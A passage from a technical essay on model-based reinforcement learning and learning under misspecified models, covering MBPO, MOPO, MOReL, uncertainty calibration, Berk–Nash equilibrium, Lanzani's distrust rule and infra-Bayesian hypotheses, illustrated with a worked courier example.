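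If the plans differ in true value, searching harder can still help. When the true values and the errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the best-looking of 10 plans appears to be worth 2.2 on average and is actually worth 1.1. The best-looking of 100 appears to be worth 3.5 and is actually worth 1.8. More search does harm when the errors are concentrated on plans that are actually worse.

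Suppose the courier knows that the road is worth 5. There are also tracks over the hills, each with a true average value of 0. The courier has tried each track only once, so the estimate for each has a standard error of 3.

| Tracks compared | Apparent value of the best track | Chance that the courier leaves the road | Average real income per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 39% | 3.1 |
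| 100 | 7.5 | 99% | 0.04 |

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proved that an imperfect world model almost always ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. A planner that searches widely is nearly certain to find such a pair.

The model's average accuracy on past data gives little warning of large errors on the option the planner picks. If the courier's records cover 900 trips by road and one on each of 100 tracks, the model's error averages only 0.24 over those trips but 7.5 on the track the courier picks. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes a similar case in which the old policy almost never takes an action that leads to a bad region. Errors about that region hardly affect the training loss, so the model can predict a reward of 20 there when the real rewards are all negative. The best plan in the model then takes that action every time. *Certified World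 Models* (Wang, 2026) points out that a model's average error does not show whether a particular rollout (a simulated run) can be trusted, or for how long.

Long plans make the selection problem worse. With two options at each step, a ten-step search compares 1,024 plans. If every branch has its own independent error, the overestimate eventually grows in proportion to the number of steps, even if the model is equally accurate at every step.

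### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that limits this growth, model-based policy optimization (MBPO). The agent acts in the real world, stores what happens and trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict it. It then picks stored states at random, runs its current policy inside the model for k steps from each one, and trains the policy on the simulated steps. A learned value function estimates the rewards beyond step k. Even if a task lasts 1,000 steps, the model never has to predict more than k steps in a row.

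The bound behind this method compares two sources of error. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let ε be the model's average error on the states that the new policy visits. For rewards of at most 1, the new policy's real value falls short of its value in the branched rollouts by at most

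2 [ γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε/(1 − γ) ]

The ε_π term arises because the rollouts start from states the old policy visited, and it shrinks as k grows. The other term is the accumulated model error. Adding one step to a rollout of length k lowers the sum in brackets by γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) and raises it by ε/(1 − γ), so the step is worth taking as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if ε is 0.05 and 11 steps if ε is 0.09. If ε is 0.1 or more, the best length under the bound is zero, which means not using the model at all.

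But the agent has data only from the old policy, so it can't measure ε directly. A cautious version of the bound replaces ε with the error on the old policy's states plus 2ε_π. That sum always exceeds ε_π, so k = 0 always gives the best bound. Janner and colleagues concluded that this version underestimates how well models generalise. They trained models on one policy's data, kept improving the policy without retraining the models, and measured the models' error on each later policy. The error rose as the policy moved further from the original, but more slowly for models trained on more data. This result justifies some use of a good model but doesn't give a reliable formula for k.

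After 300,000 real steps, MBPO had learned to control a simulated four-legged robot as well as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. On a hopping robot, lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training worked best, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The hopping robot's policy earned returns in the model that closely tracked its real returns, so there was little sign of model exploitation.

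Low one-step error is a poor guide to how long rollouts can safely be. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a model called MoSim had relatively low error over short horizons, but its error grew exponentially over longer ones. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a world model of a walking robot and compared training it on one-step targets with training it on its own multi-step predictions. Multi-step training cut the error over 368 steps by a factor of 5.9, but gave slightly worse one-step predictions in a test on short windows. Newer methods adjust rollout length to the situation. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) restricts rollouts to the part of the state space where the model is sufficiently certain.

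Short rollouts do not stop a planner from exploiting an error in the model's prediction of a single step. One simulated trip along a hill track contains the full error in the courier's estimate. MBPO can recover because the agent soon tries its new policy in the real world and adds the results to its data. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset and can't correct the model this way.

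### Penalties for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to offline learning by lowering the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error. The theory assumes that this estimate is never too low, meaning that the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is at most u(s, a) everywhere. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalty is the largest value error that one misprediction can cause, as in the proof of the simulation lemma. No policy's penalised value can then exceed its true value.

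The guarantee takes three inequalities. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised value, π any other policy, and U(π) the expected discounted sum of u along π in the model. Write Ṽ for the penalised value. Then

V(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π) ≥ V(π) − 2λU(π)

The factor of 2 appears because the model can underestimate the value of π by up to λU(π), and the penalty then subtracts another λU(π). The inequality holds for every π, including the best policy and the one that collected the data, so the chosen policy is at worst slightly worse than any policy that stays where the model is accurate.

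The theoretical λ is very conservative. At γ = 0.99 it equals 99, so an error of 0.01 in one transition cancels almost all of the largest possible reward for that step. In practice, users of MOPO choose λ themselves. If the courier subtracts 6, twice the standard error, from the estimated value of each hill track, the chance of leaving the road for one of the 100 tracks drops from 99% to about 1.2%. But the same penalty can make the courier miss a good track. If one were really worth 10, the courier would choose it only about 37% of the time.

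### An absorbing state for unfamiliar actions

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), published the same month, divides all pairs of state and action into *known* and *unknown*. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the model's error there is at most α. The agent then plans in an altered process where known pairs have their modeled consequences and every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and no exit.

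Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the starting states are known, and HALT gives −1 at every step. Let T be the time at which the best policy would first take an unknown action in the real world. With exact planning, the loss compared with that policy is at most

4γα/(1 − γ)² + 2E[γᵀ]/(1 − γ)

More data shrinks α, but the other term disappears only if the best policy never takes an unknown action. At γ = 0.99, the best and worst possible values differ by 200, and that term is 181 if the best policy first takes an unknown action after 10 steps, or 1.3 if it first takes one after 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no offline method can guarantee a smaller loss in the worst case.

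MOPO's penalty is more flexible because it lets a policy pass briefly through uncertain regions and return. MOReL ends the run at the first unknown action, which makes sense if the agent can't usefully predict what happens afterwards. For actions with moderate uncertainty, this discards information that MOPO would use.

### Coverage of one good policy

Coverage is how well the available data represent the situations a policy would lead to. A policy has good coverage in MOPO's guarantee if U(π) is small, and in MOReL's if it reaches unknown actions late or never.

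A planner can choose badly because it underrates a good policy or overrates a bad one. Data on the good policy prevent the underestimate. A pessimistic planner doesn't need data to prevent the overestimate, because it uses worst-case estimates for anything the data don't cover, so it needs data on only one good policy. A plain planner needs accurate estimates of every policy it might choose, so Zhu and colleagues bound its loss using the largest error over all policies.

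The difference matters when there are many options. Without a penalty, the courier would need five trips on each of the 100 tracks, or 500 in all, to bring the chance of leaving the road down to about 1%. With the penalty of 6, the single trip on each track is enough.

A pessimistic planner can't find a good policy that the data don't support. If the courier is pessimistic and has records only for the road, they will take the road even if the bridge is better.

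### Benchmark results from 2020 and current practice

Both 2020 papers used D4RL, a collection of recorded runs by simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MOPO had the highest average score on six of 12 datasets, and it did best when the data contained varied behaviour. On the three datasets collected by a single partly trained policy, other methods beat it, perhaps because the data varied too little for the model to generalise. On one dataset that included expert runs of the hopping robot, plain imitation scored 112 and MOPO scored 24. MOReL did best in 12 of 20 settings on an earlier benchmark, compared with five for the strongest previous method.

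The most direct evidence for MOPO's penalty comes from tasks that differed from those in the data. In one, the agent had recordings of a four-legged robot learning to run forward, and had to make it run at a 30-degree angle. The best recorded run scored 2,312 under the new reward. MOPO scored 2,531, while the same method without the penalty scored 14. The penalty's benefit varied a lot between tasks. When a simulated running robot had to jump, MOPO scored 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it.

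Researchers still build on these older methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with another policy-learning method and applies the combination to real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated run when it enters an unreliable region, which is equivalent to MOReL's absorbing state with a reward of 0. Ending the run discourages unfamiliar actions only if continuing is worth more than 0. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the dataset contains examples of it.

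*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) questions whether a penalty at every step is necessary, and uses uncertainty only to decide when to stop a rollout. Its models include layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. This kept the predicted states from growing without limit and errors from exploding over long rollouts. Some of the caution in earlier methods may therefore have made up for unstable models. Even without the penalty, though, the agent needs a good uncertainty estimate to detect when its predictions have become unreliable.

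### Can a model estimate its own error?

The guarantees for MOPO and MOReL assume that the agent has a valid upper limit on its model's error, but the practical versions use a substitute. MOPO trains several networks, each predicting an average outcome and a standard deviation, and sets u to the largest standard deviation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MOReL's practical version treats an action as unknown when the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold.

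Disagreement between models is a sign of too little data, but it may not reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose the courier fits five models to different random samples of 1,000 past crossings. None includes the wind, and all estimate a failure probability near 0.01, with a typical spread of about 0.003. On a windy day the true probability is 0.10, so the error is about 0.09, or 30 times the spread. With 100,000 crossings, the spread drops to about 0.0003, but the error is still 0.09. A penalty based on the models' disagreement would therefore almost disappear.

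Singh tested the uncertainty estimate from the 2025 work on real robots, using its released model of a four-legged robot. The ensemble's disagreement ranked its errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but was far too small to match their size. If the estimate were calibrated, about 68% of errors would be within one predicted standard deviation, and only 4.6% were. If the errors were normally distributed, that figure would mean they were about 17 times as large as predicted.

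Part of the problem was that every network received the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, which kept the networks' predictions from drifting apart as errors accumulated. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. The networks also shared most of their structure, which limited how much they could disagree, and even their one-step errors were larger than the disagreement implied.

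Raising λ can correct a constant underestimate, but here the underestimate varied with the horizon, so no single λ would make the penalty match the error throughout a long rollout. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each horizon fixed the 68% figure but still left too many large errors, which matter most for a limit on harm. The test covered one robot with one way of walking. Singh trained no policies, so the test doesn't show how much the miscalibration would reduce reward.

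Even a well-calibrated estimate of a model's error can fail when the policy changes. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested a model that predicts features of the next camera image from a robot arm. They chose a radius large enough to contain 90% of the model's past errors. With the same mix of actions, the radius contained 90.2% of new errors. When they shifted the mix strongly towards larger movements, it contained only 55%, although neither the model nor the robot had changed.

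Giving more weight to past errors from situations that the new policy would encounter more often restored coverage to about 91%, but reduced the effective number of calibration examples from 500 to 73. The method also requires the new policy's actions to appear in the old data, because it can only reweight existing examples. The experiment created its shifts by resampling 192 recorded transitions, so it was an easier test than one with a planner that generates new actions.

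Another approach trains the model to be less certain about more distant predictions. In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) use videos without recorded actions to train an ensemble to predict frames at randomly chosen distances into the future. An extra term in the loss encourages the predicted variance to grow with that distance. After further training, agents using the model clearly outperformed earlier methods on three sets of simulated control tasks, which supports using the method to prepare models for control. But the loss itself makes the variance grow, so the growth is not evidence that the variance matches the real error. Checking that would require comparing predictions with actual outcomes at each horizon, as Singh did.

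### Limiting how much the policy changes

An agent that keeps collecting data can rely less on the model's estimate of its own error. Delgrange and colleagues limit how far each new policy may move from the current one, because data collected with the current policy show how accurate the model is for similar policies. The new policy's probability of taking any action must stay between 2 − C and C times the current probability, for some C between 1 and 2, so the new policy can't take actions that the current one never takes.

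Under this restriction, the model's average error on the current policy's data limits its error for the new policy. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the new policy's real improvement is at least the improvement the model predicts minus a term proportional to the measured losses. The result assumes that episodes eventually end and that the model responds smoothly to small changes in its state. It also requires C to be less than 1/γ, which is very restrictive over long horizons. At γ = 0.99, an action's probability can rise by only about 1% of its current value in each update, so raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 would take at least 390 updates.

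The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, removes the incentive to leave the permitted range but doesn't strictly enforce the limit. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, it scored higher overall than two comparable methods and predicted the next state more accurately. The results show that small policy changes can work well in practice, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover every DeepSPI update.

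### When to avoid the unfamiliar and when to seek it

An optimistic agent seeks out the unfamiliar actions that a pessimistic agent avoids, in order to learn about them. It adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty, or plans as if those actions led to the highest possible reward. Kidambi and colleagues point out that earlier exploration algorithms, including Kearns and Singh's, divided the world into known and unknown parts but did not use the division to be pessimistic.

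Optimistic mistakes tend to correct themselves. A courier who overrates a hill track tries it, earns little and lowers the estimate, but one who underrates it never tries it, so the estimate stays too low. This favours optimism if the agent will see the results, can recover from the failures and has enough time left to use what it learns.

Suppose a new track has a one in ten chance of being worth 8 a day and is otherwise worth 0. A five-day trial is almost always enough to tell which. Compared with taking the road, which is worth 5 a day, the trial loses 25 if the track is bad. If the track is good, the courier gains 15 during the trial and another 3 on every later day. With N days remaining after the trial, the expected gain is 0.3N − 21, so the trial is worthwhile only if N is more than 70. With 300 days remaining, the expected gain is 69.

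The risk of permanent loss can reverse this conclusion. If the trial also has a 5% chance of destroying the cart and ending the business, the courier risks losing 300 days of road income, or 1,500. That lowers the expected gain by about 75, which makes the trial a bad choice. Optimism is also hard to defend if the courier must set a timetable for the whole year and can't revise it, because the courier would have to keep using the track even after learning it was bad.

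An agent can combine the two approaches by separating the actions it takes to learn from the predictions it uses to choose a policy. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses one uncertainty signal both to reward the agent for exploring unfamiliar regions where it can still learn and to exclude unreliable simulated runs from policy training. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on driving, robot control, Atari games and memory tasks. In a simulator, such an agent can explore freely because a crash does no lasting harm. On a real road, its exploration would need a limit on harm, because filtering the simulated runs doesn't make the exploratory actions safe.

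## Learning when every available hypothesis is false

An agent can fill gaps in its data by exploring, but it can't learn a truth that none of its hypotheses describe. If all of them are false, it will usually still become confident in one. Statisticians worked out which one in the 1960s. Economists later studied the harder case, in which the agent's beliefs determine its actions, which in turn determine what it observes.

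### Berk's theorem

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a prior probability. After every observation, it multiplies that probability by the one the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales. With two hypotheses q₁ and q₂, the odds after t observations are

prior odds × [q₁(y₁)/q₂(y₁)] × … × [q₁(yₜ)/q₂(yₜ)]

Suppose the observations come independently from a true distribution p that matches neither hypothesis. The average logarithm of these ratios then approaches R(p‖q₂) − R(p‖q₁), where R is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The odds therefore change roughly in proportion to

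exp( t × [R(p‖q₂) − R(p‖q₁)] )

and the hypothesis with the smaller divergence ends up with almost all the probability.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved that belief ends up confined to a set of hypotheses, which depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution. With finitely many hypotheses, the set contains those with the smallest divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that, under some conditions, belief also concentrates near the closest hypotheses in much richer models.

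If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, belief may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but a gambler thinks it lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are ten ahead, the odds are 58 to 1 in favour of 60%. Sooner or later tails will be ten ahead, and the odds will be 58 to 1 the other way. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which belief settles on a single hypothesis.

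The hypothesis closest to the truth may not lead to the best decisions. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives an example in which a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a gambler considers only the hypotheses that it does so 90% or 40% of the time. The gambler can bet 1 on either side or stay out. The divergence from the truth is 0.31 for the 90% hypothesis and 0.08 for the 40% one, so after 100 tosses the typical odds are about ten billion to one in favour of 40%. The gambler therefore bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss. Someone who believed the 90% hypothesis would bet on heads and win an average of 0.2 per toss.

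The 90% hypothesis fits badly because it gives tails a probability of 0.1, when 40% of the tosses are tails. But the bet depends only on whether the estimate is above or below one half.

Learning more slowly can help. In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) study an agent that moves only part of the way towards each Bayesian update, in steps that shrink over time. They prove that its predictions approach the best *mixture* of its hypotheses. A weight of 0.4 on the 90% hypothesis and 0.6 on the other gives a 60% chance of heads, so a slow learner would end up betting on heads. The proof covers an agent that observes but does not act, and the method fails if no mixture is close to the truth.

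### A courier who ignores the rain

Suppose the bridge fails with probability 0.005 on dry days and 0.2 on rainy ones, and a fifth of days are rainy. The courier believes the failure probability is the same every day. The constant rate closest to the truth is the average, 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.044. This is just below the break-even point of 0.045, so the courier crosses every day.

| Policy | Failures per day | Average income per day |
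|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 0.044 | 5.16 |
| Cross only when dry | 0.004 | 8.56 |
| Never cross | 0 | 5 |

On rainy days, crossing is worth 10 − 110 × 0.2 = −12, which is 17 less than taking the road. As with the courier who ignored the wind, more data only confirms the average. Slower learning would not help either, because any mixture of constant rates is another constant rate.

The courier would abandon the better policy even after starting with it. A courier who crossed only on dry days would see a failure rate of 0.005, conclude that the bridge was safe, and start crossing in the rain.

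A pessimistic start causes the opposite problem. A courier who starts with an estimate of 0.06 takes the road, learns nothing about the bridge, and so never changes the estimate. This can also happen to a courier whose hypotheses include the truth, but a false model class makes the mistake harder to correct, because even trying the bridge would not teach the courier about rain.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

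Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced a concept that covers both traps. Let s be what the agent sees before acting, such as the weather, and let σ(x | s) be the probability that it then takes action x. The misfit of a hypothesis θ is

K(σ, θ) = Σ p(s) σ(x | s) R( Q(s, x) ‖ Q_θ(s, x) )

Here p(s) is the probability of seeing s, Q(s, x) is the true distribution of outcomes, and Q_θ(s, x) is the distribution the hypothesis predicts. The sum covers all situations and actions, and weights an error about an action by how often the agent takes that action.

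A strategy σ is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if it is optimal under some belief that gives probability only to hypotheses that minimise K for σ. Always crossing is an equilibrium under the belief that the failure rate is 0.044. Never crossing is also an equilibrium, under the belief that the rate is 0.06, because the bridge then has no weight in the sum and every failure rate fits equally well. Crossing only when dry is not an equilibrium, because the best-fitting rate would be 0.005, and under that belief the courier should also cross in the rain.

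Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles, it settles on such an equilibrium. The theorem covers agents who maximise each period's expected payoff and whose payoffs vary slightly at random. It does not guarantee that behaviour settles, and Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that sometimes it does not.

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples shows why. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and on average sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenue of 68 and 20. The monopolist assumes that demand falls along a straight line, but considers only lines that are too flat. After a long time at the low price, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, which would bring in 100, so the monopolist raises the price. After a long time at the high price, every line that fits predicts more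 revenue at the low price. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist mixes the two prices and charges the high one in 1 period out of 36. Average revenue is then 66.7, so the false model costs the monopolist only 2% of its revenue.

Some false models do no harm. Suppose a worker believes that the marginal tax rate is constant when it actually rises with income. If the worker models the tax as a straight line through zero, the worker mistakes the average rate for the marginal one. The average rate is lower, so the worker works too much. If the line can also have an intercept, the worker is still wrong about the tax at other incomes, but learns the correct marginal rate at the income actually earned and chooses the best level of effort. Esponda and Pouzo prove this for smooth tax schedules and normally distributed income shocks.

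In 2021 they extended the concept to Markov decision processes. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes the equilibrium as a long-run distribution over states and actions. The agent believes the transition models that are closest to the truth when states and actions are weighted by that distribution.

For example, suppose the bridge fails with probability 0.03 after a successful delivery, but with probability 0.2 on the day after a failure, because of loose planks. A courier who believes the rate is constant and crosses every day faces the higher risk on 3.6% of days, learns a rate of 0.036, and earns 6.02 a day. Taking the road after each failure would earn 6.65, but the courier would then learn a rate of 0.03 and see no reason to keep taking the road. The policy affects the fitted model through both the states the agent visits and the actions it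 takes.

### Learning that makes decisions worse

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent that is wrong about one quantity and tries to learn another. Their agent overrates its own ability and never revises that opinion. In their main example, its output is

q = a + φ − L(e − φ) + noise

where a is ability, φ is some fact about the world, e is the action, and L is the loss from an action that does not match φ. The best action is e = φ.

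Let A and Φ be the true values, and ã the agent's inflated view of its ability. If the agent believes φ, it chooses e = φ and expects ã + φ. Its average surprise is the real average minus the expected one:

surprise(φ) = [A + Φ − L(φ − Φ)] − [ã + φ]

A belief is stable only if the surprise is zero. When the agent believes the true value Φ, the surprise is A − ã, which is negative, so the agent cannot keep that belief.

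Suppose a courier has to match a cart's load to a horse's strength. The courier's skill and the horse's strength are both 10, but the courier believes their own skill is 11. Each unit of mismatch between load and strength lowers the result by 0.8. The courier keeps each load long enough to learn its average result before changing it.

| Load | Output expected at first | Actual output | New estimate of the horse's strength |
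|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 20 | 9.44 |
| 9.44 | 20.44 | 19.56 | 8.95 |
| 8.95 | 19.95 | 19.16 | 8.51 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 5 |

The courier blames the horse for the first disappointing result and lightens the load. The lighter load lowers output further, which the courier takes as more evidence that the horse is weak. This stops only when the courier thinks the horse is half as strong as it is. Overestimating skill by 1 then leads to a loss of 4 a day. If the courier had been unable to change the load, the estimate of the horse's strength would have stopped at 9.44 and the load would have stayed at its best value.

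If each unit of mismatch causes a loss of k, with k below 1, the overestimate D = ã − A leads to a final loss of kD/(1 − k). With D = 1, the loss is 1 at k = 0.5 and 9 at k = 0.9. The courier therefore ends up further from the right load when the right load matters more. Heidhues and colleagues prove this pattern for a general class of problems and show that, under further conditions, the agent's beliefs reach the stable point with probability 1.

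Underconfidence does much less damage. A courier who puts their own skill at 9 does better than expected and overrates the horse as a result. The courier then overloads it, which lowers output and provides evidence that the estimate of the horse is too high. That estimate stops at 10.56, and the loss is only 0.44.

Overconfidence is harmless if the two quantities affect output only through one combined number. Suppose output depends only on the load and the total of skill and strength, so the best load depends on that total. The courier who believes in a skill of 11 infers a strength of 9, which gives the correct total of 20 and therefore the right load. An agent is normally worse off if its data can't separate two causes, but here the courier's error about strength cancels the error about skill.

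*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* tested the theory on people. It found that letting overconfident participants experiment and gather new information did not help them, and sometimes made their beliefs worse.

### Distrust that grows with misfit

The agents discussed so far never consider that all their hypotheses might be wrong. Lanzani's agent allows for that possibility without knowing what is missing. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but values each action with the entropy penalty from robust planning. Its criterion is related to the one Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derived from axioms, but averages the penalised values over the hypotheses instead of taking the lowest.

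The new element is that the size of the penalty depends on the data. Let κ be the agent's distrust, which is the inverse of the λ used for robust planning. After t periods,

κ = (1/ct) × log( best likelihood in a wider class / best likelihood among the agent's hypotheses )

The wider class has to include the truth. The constant c sets how much misfit the agent tolerates. If the hypotheses fit well, κ falls towards zero and the agent maximises expected value. If they fit badly, the agent becomes cautious.

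Lanzani requires such an agent to be *safe*, meaning that its long-run average payoff is at most slightly below what it could guarantee whatever happens. For the courier, that guarantee is the 5 from the road. An agent that fully trusts its hypotheses can do worse. Suppose one engineer puts the bridge's failure probability at 0.01 and another at 0.2, when it is really 0.06. The first estimate has the smaller divergence from the truth, 0.059 against 0.079, so a courier who fully trusts the engineers comes to believe it. The courier then keeps taking the bridge indefinitely, expecting 8.9 a day but earning 3.4 on average.

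With c = 1, crossing every day would raise Lanzani's κ to 0.059. Crossing would then appear to be worth about −24, so the courier switches to the road. The hypotheses predict the road's payoff perfectly, so the average misfit falls while the courier takes the road. When κ drops below 0.024, crossing looks better again. In the long run the courier crosses on about 40% of days and earns 4.35. With c = 0.1, the courier crosses on 4% of days and earns 4.94.

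Lanzani proves that, for any decision problem and any tolerated shortfall, a small enough c makes the agent safe. The same rule keeps an agent from being needlessly cautious when its hypotheses are nearly right. Such an agent does almost as well as the worst outcome that a trusting agent with a correct model could get. An agent can meet that standard and still be trapped, for example by never trying the bridge.

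A rule that is much more lenient or much more demanding fails one of these two tests in some problems. For example, dividing the total misfit by √t instead of t makes even a tiny error count more and more as t grows. If the bridge's failure probability were 0.011, the first engineer would be almost right, but a courier using this rule would still take the road nearly every day and give up 3.8 each time.

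Lanzani also describes where each kind of agent ends up if it settles on an action whose outcomes none of its hypotheses fits exactly:

- A lenient agent ends in a Berk–Nash equilibrium.
- A demanding agent ends up using maximin over every distribution that its hypotheses don't rule out as impossible.
- An agent that uses the average misfit ends up with its best-fitting hypotheses and an entropy penalty set by how badly they fit.

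The third agent may keep switching between actions, as the courier does. If the share of time it spends on each action settles, those shares satisfy a similar condition. Lanzani uses this to explain cycles in monetary policy. Lanzani's central bank does not realise that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under that policy its models fit badly, so it becomes cautious and switches to a conservative policy. The models then fit well, so the bank trusts them again and returns to the aggressive policy.

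Distrust can push decisions in the wrong direction. A buyer who ignores the link between a seller's asking price and the quality of the goods may bid too low, and distrust worsens this mistake by making it even more attractive to stay out of the market. Also, no single value of c suits every problem.

### What tests of fit can reveal

Lanzani's agent in effect runs a continuous test of fit, so it can respond only to errors that show up in its data. The courier who ignores the rain would pass any test based on failures alone if rain falls independently from day to day, because the record then looks exactly like that of a bridge that fails with probability 0.044 every day. If rainy days came in spells, the failures would cluster, and the courier could notice that something was wrong.

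Recording the weather makes the error easy to find. In 100 crossings, the courier would typically see four failures on 20 rainy days and at most one on 80 dry days. If the failure rate were 0.044 on every crossing, the chance of four or more failures in 20 crossings would be about 1%. But the courier has to suspect that the weather matters before recording it or comparing the two kinds of day.

A poor fit can also come from an error unrelated to the bad decision. In one of Lanzani's examples, a worker can earn 1 or 2 before tax. The average tax rate is 25% on an income of 1 and 50% on an income of 2, and earning 2 takes extra effort that is as bad for the worker as losing 0.4 of income. Earning 1 is therefore worth 0.75, and earning 2 is worth 0.6. A worker who earns 2 and thinks the 50% rate would also apply to an income of 1 values earning 1 at only 0.5, and so keeps working too much.

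The worker's model also assumes that the random variation in the tax rate has a variance of 2, when the true variance is 1. Only this error affects the fit, and it produces a misfit of 0.097 per period. If c is below about 0.83, the resulting distrust makes the worker settle on the lower income, which is the right choice. Between 0.83 and 2.9 neither income is stable, and above 2.9 the worker stays with the higher one. (Lanzani's text gives c = 10 for this example, but its calculation requires c = 0.1.) If the worker had the variance right, the model would fit perfectly and the distrust would disappear, but the worker would still be wrong about the lower income.

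Heidhues and colleagues prove a similar result for their overconfident agent. If the agent subtracts its predictions from an unlimited record of outcomes, the differences have exactly the distribution that the noise should have, so the agent finds nothing wrong. The error stays hidden because the agent's actions have almost stopped varying. The overconfident courier correctly predicts an output of 16 with a load of 5, but predicts 12 with a load of 10, when the true figure is 20. A few trips with the heavier load would expose the error, but they look like a waste to the courier because the model predicts a lower output.

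A good fit therefore supports a model only for the actions in the data. The courier who never crosses has a model that fits every observation, and Lanzani's κ is zero. To test the estimate of 0.06, the courier would have to use the bridge. If the courier holds that estimate as firmly as if it came from three failures in 50 crossings, the estimate would fall below the break-even point after about 500 more crossings, on average. But a courier who still believed in a constant rate would then start crossing every day, including in the rain.

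## Acting on hypotheses that describe only part of the world

An agent whose hypotheses are all false can look for a true one that describes only a small part of the world, such as "the bridge rarely fails on dry days", and choose a policy based on what that hypothesis guarantees. If the agent is part of the world it is learning about, it cannot have a complete true hypothesis, because that hypothesis would have to describe the agent itself and everyone else whose behaviour matters.

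### Why a complete hypothesis is out of reach

An agent could in principle store a compressed description of itself, since a short program can print its own text. Using the description to predict the world step by step is harder, because the agent would have to compute everything the world computes, including its own predictions, before the events happen. Appel and Kosoy (2025) add in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of physical law would be too large to work with.

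Other agents can make a complete hypothesis impossible even in a simple world. Suppose an inspector has a copy of the courier's forecasting method and closes the bridge on exactly the days when the courier gives closure a probability below one half. The courier then gives each day's actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so after 20 days the probability of the whole record is below one in a million. But if the courier had given this pattern of closures a prior probability of one in a million, the probability of the record could never fall below that. The same argument works for any positive prior probability, so the true pattern can't be among the courier's hypotheses.

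A related problem arises when two learners, Alice and Bob, face each other and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, and if Bob uses one that does, Alice's assumption is false. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) write in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that finding a natural, general class that contains the strategies that learn to do well against it is still an open problem, despite some recent progress.

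The usual alternative is to assume nothing about the world and require only that the agent do nearly as well as the best policy in some class. Kosoy and Pathak argue that meeting this goal in reinforcement learning usually takes an impractical amount of data.

### Hypotheses as sets of distributions

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 as a way to learn without a complete hypothesis. In its basic form, a hypothesis M gives each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes. The hypothesis is true if the world's actual distribution lies in the set at every step. The actual distribution can change from step to step within the set, and can even depend on the agent's earlier actions.

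The agent values a payoff f by its *lower expectation*, the lowest expected value over the set Ψ:

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

The agent then picks the policy with the highest lower expectation. This is the maximin rule from robust planning, but here the agent has many candidate sets and has to learn which of them hold.

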